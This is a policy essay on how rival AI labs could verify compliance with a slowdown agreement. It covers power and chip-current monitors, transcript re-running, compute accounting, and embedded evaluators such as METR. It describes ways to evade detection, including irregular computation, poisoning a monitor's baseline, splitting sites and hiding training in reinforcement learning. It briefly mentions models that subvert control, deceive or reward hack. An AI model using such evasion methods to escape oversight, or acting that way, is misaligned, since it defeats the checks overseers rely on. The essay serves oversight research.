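**Network measurement** relies on the constant exchange of results between chips training the same model. Taps between the chips could record this traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work, although Baker and colleagues expect that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler option, a gateway device at the edge of the cluster that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving. The lab must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. A secret run inside the cluster might need little outside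 traffic for weeks, but its data has to get in and the finished model has to get out. The gateway can't help with data centres that inspectors don't know exist, a problem the design expressly leaves aside.

**Power measurement** can use a meter that the lab does not control. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a brief exchange of results, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre and wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

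Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the run. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of calculation in each step drastically. It concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program caught at least 87 per cent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, training this irregularly also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. If the same held for the example, the 96-day run would take between 186 and 354 days, too long for a lab that had to win a decisive lead within six months.

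These results come from simulated data, and any other load with a similar rhythm would trigger a false alarm. A larger problem for anyone drafting an agreement is that the simulated run drew 90 per cent of the power going to AI work. The simulation treated smaller training runs as innocent background, and a secret run on 3 per cent of a large site's chips would resemble that background.

A sensor on each chip gives finer data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. In earlier studies, researchers built programs that learned from examples to recognise training. These were 97 to 98 per cent accurate, but their detection rate fell as low as 43 per cent when the operator disguised training in a way the examples did not cover. Kimpson's method instead used only permitted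 work as its baseline and flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of five-second stretches of hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between training and permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

An attacker would target the recording of permitted work. If the lab secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, training will look normal afterwards. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. This reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and no alarm revealed the failure. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip runs during the recording.

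The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips and ignore isolated alarms. Nobody knows how well that would work, because Kimpson tested only one chip, with a model of 168 million weights, which is far smaller than frontier models.

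### Re-running parts of a declared run

Power meters cannot show whether training is permitted. Suppose the lab admits to the run but says it used only permitted data and stopped at 10^26 operations. Shavit's scheme requires the lab to keep a transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training that starts from the same weights and uses the same data gives almost the same result, so an inspector can start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next one, and compare the result with the lab's copy.

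Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats a sample. Suppose the transcript divides the run into 1,000 equal segments, of which the lab has falsified 50. The inspector needs to repeat 45 random segments for a 90 per cent chance of including a falsified one. That takes only 4.5 per cent of the original compute, but the inspector has to use chips that both sides trust, and there may not be many. On 1,000 trusted chips, the 45 segments would take about 130 days, longer than the original run.

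If the lab has falsified only one segment, checking 45 at random has less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. Also checking the segments where the weights changed unusually fast would be sensible, since a lab that packed a lot of secret training into one segment would probably cause a jump in the weights there.

Repeating the work honestly will not give exactly the same result, because small rounding differences between chips add up. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes such checks for customers who pay another company to train or run a model, and it accepts numerical differences within a set tolerance. The customer repeats blocks of the work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Each block depends only on the model's state at its boundaries, so the customer can check many blocks at once. The tolerance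 must be loose enough to avoid accusing honest labs but tight enough to catch a lab that makes small changes.

Re-running can show that a declared run was real, but not that it was the only one. To rule out other runs, inspectors have to know how much computation the chips could have done in the time. Suppose the lab says that each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 operations a second when the true figure was 5 × 10^14. The declared run would have finished in 77 days, leaving 19 days in which the chips could have performed another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the declared run, while the transcript still passed every test. Baker and colleagues list the need for better estimates of achievable efficiency among the open research problems.

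### When the lab splits the work or uses reinforcement learning

If the lab divides its 30,000 chips among ten sites, each needs only 3.3 megawatts. Satellite images become nearly useless, and at a large site the chips' power use can't be distinguished from the rest. But the total number of chips stays the same, so sales records and rental contracts are as informative as before. Random inspections also remain as effective, provided that inspectors draw their sample from all the sites together. Shavit recommends the same kind of pooled sampling when several companies each contribute a few chips to a shared run. The sites also have to exchange results over long distances, which slows the run or forces them to exchange less often. A gateway at each site would record this traffic.

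Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers. If attempts take up 90 per cent of the operations and updates to the weights take up 10 per cent, then 27,000 of the 30,000 chips appear to be serving customers, and a monitor built to recognise training can detect only the other 3,000. The attempts do not require tightly connected chips, so the lab can spread them over whatever chips it rents. It can also start from a model it already has, so there is no new pretraining run to discover and, as Kaplan points out, no change in pretraining loss.

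Re-running an attempt also becomes harder because models choose their words partly at random, so an inspector may get a different answer even if the lab was honest. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this randomness, but the lab would have to record far more detail about each attempt.

Verification has become harder as labs have grown. A lab with a million comparable chips could finish the example's run in under three days, long before a monthly inspection, or take the full 96 days and use only 3 per cent of its chips. To rule out the slower run, compute accounting would have to be accurate to within 3 per cent of the lab's total computing power.

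### How ready the methods are

Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could eventually be confident in verification. But they expected that cheats could get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Harack and colleagues at Oxford also described network-level checks. Later work has produced more detailed designs and some small tests.

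| Method | Evidence by late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-level logging | Shavit's design; some of the security features are already common | Firmware and hardware that all parties have vetted |
| Network gateway | A schematic design | A device that both sides trust |
| Power at the whole site | Simulation | Measurements from a real site with many chips |
| Current at each chip | Tests on one chip | Tests on clusters, and against cheats who adapt |
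| Re-running segments | A pilot on one rack | Trusted clusters, and tests for forged transcripts |

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's arrangement is particularly valuable because both companies have an interest in making verification look promising.

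Amodo dates the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3. Six years later, researchers were testing individual racks, while the example involves 30,000 chips. We can't predict from this when technical checks will be ready, and more money could speed up the work a lot. But labs that wanted an agreement in 2027 would probably have to start with contracts, bills and reports from providers, and add technical checks as they became reliable.

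### Checks between companies and checks between states

Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, designed schemes to withstand governments, which can employ skilled hackers, put pressure on chipmakers and conceal whole facilities. Companies in one country are easier to check in these respects. They answer to the same courts, and a lab that built a secret data centre would have to keep its builders, electricity supplier and investors quiet. They also buy from the same manufacturers. Parekh notes in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has arranged $517 billion of compute, that OpenAI plans to spend $750 billion, and that Nvidia supplies both. The two labs could accept Nvidia's firmware as neutral more easily than the Chinese and American governments could. But companies lack the intelligence agencies that governments use to check what they are told, and may not lawfully spy on one another.

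Shared suppliers have their own interests in what they report, however. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind. If Google reported that Anthropic had exceeded a limit, the report might be true, or Google might be trying to hurt a rival, even if that annoyed a customer. AMD, by contrast, has a reason to keep quiet about a breach. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to take two gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $5 billion, according to The Signal (2026). An agreement could penalise providers for false reports and have the auditor compare each report with readings from a power meter that the provider does not control.

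Governments worry most about revealing military secrets, but a lab's training transcript contains its choice of data, its methods and its efficiency, which a competitor would like to copy. Even a summary can be sensitive, because a lab that learned that its rival had moved half its chips into reinforcement learning would know a good deal about the rival's next model. Labs would therefore want an auditor who sees the details and tells the others only whether a lab has complied. Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, such as that certain chips are running models and not training them, while the lab withholds its weights and data.

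### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

On 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the company published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported how much AI research AI itself was doing, how closely the company oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details:

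- **Research by AI.** Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It performed none of the work entirely by itself. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude models investigated and graded how far AI had automated them.
- **Oversight.** In August a monitoring system blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions by agents. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, of which about 50 reach a person.
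- **Compute.** From 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate, because it excluded work that improved both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers.

A rival could confirm very little of this. It could estimate Anthropic's total compute from chip sales, spending and power supplies, as Epoch AI does. But safety and capability research can use the same chips in the same building, and they would look alike from outside. Anthropic also chose the week, defined the categories and used its own models as graders. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the company's statement that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That is fair for total compute but much less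 so for how a lab divides it.

Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic's figure of 12 per cent measures. 凤凰网 describes it as the share of AI-run research devoted to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven work. A rival trying to check Anthropic's arithmetic would first need a common definition. Anthropic acknowledged that comparisons between labs require common methods and independent verification, and said it would let embedded evaluators monitor the figures.

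The most detailed plan for making such figures checkable appeared two months later. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what model and data it involved. The lab would sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a lab that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its compute used for improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and uses most of the freed compute to serve customers.

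Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the totals in documents where false statements are punished, such as financial reports. They concede that their basic method would fail if a lab were under strong pressure to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of all the lab's compute, a lab with a million chips could still hide 60,000 of them, enough to finish the example training run in 48 days. The disclosures would expose a lab that quietly abandoned its promise, but not one that mostly kept it while training one secret model.

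Classifying the jobs would also cause disputes. Dean and Larsen's scheme counts the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as "internal inference", along with evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. The auditor would have to separate out those attempts to measure how much compute was improving capabilities. Labs would be tempted to describe capabilities work as safety research or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting harmless research does less damage than leaving a loophole. The safest definition would count everything a lab does as capabilities work, but then a lab would have no reason to move compute into safety.

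Lifland points out that even perfect records of a lab's own chips would miss any research the lab did with a competitor's publicly available model. The competitor's accounts would list that work as ordinary service to a customer.

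## Checking safeguards from inside a lab

An auditor could account for every chip a lab owns and still not know whether the lab's safeguards work. To find out, the auditor needs access to unreleased models, incident records and frank conversations with staff, and competitors would want the same access. Labs began giving outsiders this much access only in 2026, so there is little experience to judge by.

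### Why safeguards are harder to verify than chips

Inspectors have no agreed unit for measuring safeguards, whereas two inspectors who count the chips in a building should get the same number. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that labs' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

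The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 10,000. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while one who makes 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. Both could honestly report opposite results for the same model. Such a rare failure would still matter, because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and one in 10,000 of those is more than 100,000. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that in 2025 the evaluation group METR had only a short time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and thought that more effort would have produced higher scores.

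Models also change after testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. That helps, but a lab can retrain a model the following week or put it inside different software. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that a weaker model may outperform a stronger one if it has a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

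The best evidence about a lab's safeguards is confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. A chip count is sensitive too, but a rival cannot learn from it how to train a better model.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for a lab to write its own report. In February 2026 Anthropic published one arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its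 own tests supported it and no such automation had been publicly reported. A rival that had only Anthropic's report would have been right to reject its evidence as inadequate, even though the conclusion was probably true.

METR could judge the report better than a rival could because Anthropic had shown it non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from METR's earlier review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That evidence included five passages missing from the sabotage report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had tried a similar arrangement in 2025, when it showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

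Rivals can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. Anthropic tested models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over many turns of conversation. According to VentureBeat, the company said that labs benefit from sharing what they learn because no single team can explore every useful test design. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than one of its own models, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were rigging the results. But if the labs extended the testing from public models to unreleased ones, each would be letting its competitor's engineers examine its next product.

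In the third arrangement, outsiders do the checking before a launch. OpenAI has given independent teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams examined deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes the teams' findings in its own launch documents "where possible and relevant", but a sceptical rival would want to know who decides which findings are relevant.

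Embedded evaluators, the fourth arrangement, work inside the lab, and can in principle watch a model during training and examine the procedures around it.

| Arrangement | Access | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published report | Whatever the lab's staff can see | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Rivals' tests of each other | Models already on sale | Each lab, for its own testers | Each lab | Each lab, though public models leave little to hide |
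| Outside tests and reviews | Early models, or an unredacted report and answers to questions | Depends on the contract | The lab, the evaluator or both | The lab, for its own secrets |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, data and staff, within agreed terms | Depends on the contract; METR took no fee from Anthropic | The evaluator | The lab |

In all four arrangements the lab under examination has some control over what its rivals finally read.

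### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes this access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them, even if METR thinks the redaction hides an embarrassment rather than a trade secret.

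Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

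OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, disputes, and conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods.

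Two of the assessors have described their projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo won the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which staff will work on site to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

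NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose promise of an outside auditor is much vaguer than Altman's pledge.

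The difference in scope matters more for an agreement between labs than for research. Transluce can do excellent work on OpenAI's alignment tests without learning that another team there has started a forbidden training run. The time limits are also a problem, since a lab that knows when its assessors will leave could wait until then to break the agreement. But labs can accept a narrow scope more easily, and narrow questions are often easier to answer.

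### METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough test so far of what an embedded evaluator can find and report. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Although it covers the pace of capabilities rather than safeguards, its findings bear on several of the limits that labs have discussed, and the investigation ran into the difficulties that any safeguards audit would face.

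Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the review between 12 August and 29 October. That is a little over half a year of one person's work. They held around fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also supplied measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its staff, and forecasts for a future model.

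METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

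METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes, such as more compute, for about 0.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether findings depended on what was missing,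 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Even if METR had been able to publish everything, readers might still have disagreed with it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra had argued in September that readers should have to trust only an evaluator's honesty, and should see enough evidence to form their own view of hard scientific questions.

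The access did let METR find a discrepancy that no outsider could have found. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but without METR a rival would have had the wrong impression.

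### What a rival could learn from the published version

A rival could learn a good deal about Anthropic's strength. It would know that the company was probably progressing about twice as fast as before, that AI was probably the main cause, and that Anthropic's unreleased models mattered to the estimate. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

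A rival would learn much less about how long it could safely wait. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A rival would need that analysis to estimate how long a secret programme would take to gain a decisive lead, and therefore how quickly inspectors would have to detect it.

This is nearly the opposite of what an agreement needs. The published findings could frighten a competitor into racing, a danger that the model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates. The missing evidence might have helped the competitor decide whether its fear was justified. However, METR was not checking compliance, and the public has good reason to want to know how fast AI is improving.

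The case also shows how hard it would be to judge whether a lab has crossed a numerical limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version, so a rival could have made the same inference. Anthropic could reply that METR's central figure was 1.9, which is below two, but METR's interval is consistent with either conclusion.

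Rivals might also learn of a breach late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If crossing it had breached an agreement, rivals would have learned of the possible breach 113 days later. If six months of secret work is enough for a decisive lead, they would then have had about ten weeks left to respond.

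### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, and Amodei drew the same parallel when he proposed embedded evaluators in September. But their legal positions are very different. An American bank examiner works for a regulator that can by law demand a bank's records, order it to stop an unsafe practice and fine it, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there.

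Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants. These ties would worry a rival, but METR's record in 2026 counts against the idea that Anthropic has captured it. METR called the evidence in one of the company's reports inadequate, criticised the wording of another, and told the public how much Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic did not lose a product over any of this, however, and a finding that delayed a valuable model would be a harder test of both organisations.

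Examiners also differ from evaluators in who receives their findings. A bank examiner reports in confidence to an authority that can act, so the bank's secrets can be kept without weakening the case against it. METR can only publish its findings, so when Anthropic redacts a passage, it hides it from competitors and also from everyone who might act on it.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying the missing information could accelerate other developers. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the case for not publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence,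 and asked for it by 11 December. Byrne's distinction is a good one and also applies to rival labs, which do not need to see the evidence themselves if somebody they trust can see it and has the power to respond.

Legal powers do not guarantee that an examiner will be strict. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that Congress's audit office warned that one US bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, did not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Supervisors who deal with the same bank for years may come to share its views. Governments can also weaken supervision. In September the head of another regulator limited how many days examiners may spend at banks, according to *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes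 a dispute over recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally.

Banking offers a more practical model for handling secrets. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US regulators decided in July to restrict how they send and store their most sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it on the bank's premises, and to tell banks of any compromise within 72 hours. Evaluators need similar rules. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who broke into its systems might hope to find both companies' secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent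 more on security.

### What would make a report credible to a competitor

If OpenAI read a favourable report on Anthropic's safeguards, it would first want to know whether the evaluators had seen as much at Anthropic as they had at OpenAI. A clean report means less if the investigation was narrow, and a lab could look worse than its rival merely because it gave evaluators more access. An agreement would therefore have to give evaluators the same access at every lab, down to the stages of training they may observe, the kinds of records they may read and the categories of information a lab may redact.

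METR's pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. The four rivals accepted roughly the same examination within the same month, and redactions interfered with it much less than they had at Anthropic in the autumn. One likely reason is that a report on the risk of misaligned agents doesn't have to explain what makes a lab's research fast.

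OpenAI would also want both labs to face the same tests. Solaiman complains that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. Each lab could contribute the tests it most wanted its rivals to pass, and the evaluator could run the whole set at every lab. The evaluator would have to keep some tests secret until it ran them, or labs would train on them. The agreement should also set a minimum effort, such as the number of attempts and the hours of expert time, because an evaluator who did too little could miss problems and report an unsafe model as safe.

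Money is the easiest part to fix. If a lab chooses and pays its own evaluator, a competitor will suspect that it chose a lenient one. Labs could instead pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire evaluators, assign them to labs and rotate them. Assuming each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, placing six at each of five labs would cost $15 million a year, or about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three and a half hours. The same fund should cover any free tokens the evaluators receive. Qualified people are much scarcer than money, and those who know enough to judge a frontier lab often have friends at one or hope to work at one.

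Finally, the report's conclusion must not reveal secrets. Some cartels solved a similar problem by giving their figures to an outside accountant, who told the members only what they needed to know. An evaluator could likewise report only whether a lab had passed or failed. This works for specific claims, such as that the lab ran the agreed tests on every model above a certain size, or that no team used a model internally before it had passed them. Experts have not agreed on what would make a lab's safeguards adequate, so a pass or fail result does not suit that broader claim.

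Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because such bare verdicts give other labs and outside scientists too little information. Competitors learn how to make their own models safer mainly from what other labs publish, and outside scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one only by reading the evidence. Labs could in theory share safety methods privately, but Cotra says that people have tried this and found it very difficult. An agreement could have evaluators publish the tests, the effort spent and whatever evidence about safety they could, and give only a pass or a fail where the details would speed up a rival's research. A second evaluator from the common pool could examine the secret evidence separately, so that rivals would not have to rely on one organisation's reading of ambiguous data.

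Even a test that reports only pass or fail gives a lab's rivals some information. If the lab fails a test of whether it is below a capability limit, rivals learn that it has reached that capability, and monthly results on a series of limits would show them roughly how fast it is advancing. Labs can reveal less by setting few limits, but they can't avoid revealing something, because nobody can punish a breach that nobody may disclose.

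The evaluator must also be able to report that it could not reach a verdict because the lab refused access or redacted important evidence. METR's right to disclose redactions and Apollo's right to explain its limits are early versions of this. If the lab does not correct the problem within a few days, the agreement should treat it as harshly as a failure, because otherwise any lab that expected to fail would withhold access or evidence.

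## Reading job moves, leaks and whistleblower reports

A lab's staff see far more than an outside evaluator, who sees what the lab has agreed to show. Staff also change jobs, talk to reporters, resign in public and occasionally complain to regulators. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers among their six layers of verification, and Amodo, whose business is building technical checks, wants whistleblowers alongside those checks. Rivals get information from staff without any agreement, but they can't choose what it is about or when it arrives.

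The table gives rough judgements for each channel.

| Channel | What rivals tend to learn | How late | Breach it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employer | Methods, priorities, who works on what | Weeks to a year | A secret training run, if the recruit knew of it and will talk |
| Press leaks | What many staff heard at once, and sometimes documents | Days for a company meeting, months or years for a small circle | A promise that staff argued about in writing |
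| Public resignations and letters | What the writers think of the labs | Often long after the events | Usually none |
| Suppliers and contractors | Orders for chips, power and training data | Weeks, and sometimes before the work starts | Too much compute, or a forbidden kind of training |
| Investors | Revenue, spending and plans | A quarter or more | A pause that never reduced the bills |
| Reports to regulators | Nothing until the regulator acts | Months to years | Only a breach that is also illegal |

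### Staff who change employer

California law makes it easy to change jobs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops people from working in their trade, and since January 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to one for up to a year, which is long enough for a six-month secret programme to end before they join a rival.

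Senior people change jobs often. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer was leaving Google again, two years after it had brought him back in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Meta hired its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, from OpenAI during its expensive 2025 recruiting drive. Groups sometimes move together, as when OpenAI hired several people from the startup Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026.

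A researcher who moved in June could tell a new employer whether the old one had already crossed a capability limit, but not what it trained in August. Sharing such information would also be a legal risk. A lab's unreleased training plans are valuable because rivals don't know them, so they would probably count as trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the old employer could sue both the recruit and a new employer that knowingly used the information. Sensible labs therefore tell recruits to bring nothing from their old employer.

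In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against it. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The copying began in May 2022, but Google did not realise what had happened until December 2023.

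Neither case concerned a broken promise about safety. The Google files described how the company's chips and clusters worked, which might help someone estimate Google's computing power but would not show what it was training. A lab that learned of a rival's breach from stolen files would also find it awkward to accuse the rival, because it would have to explain how it knew.

### Leaks

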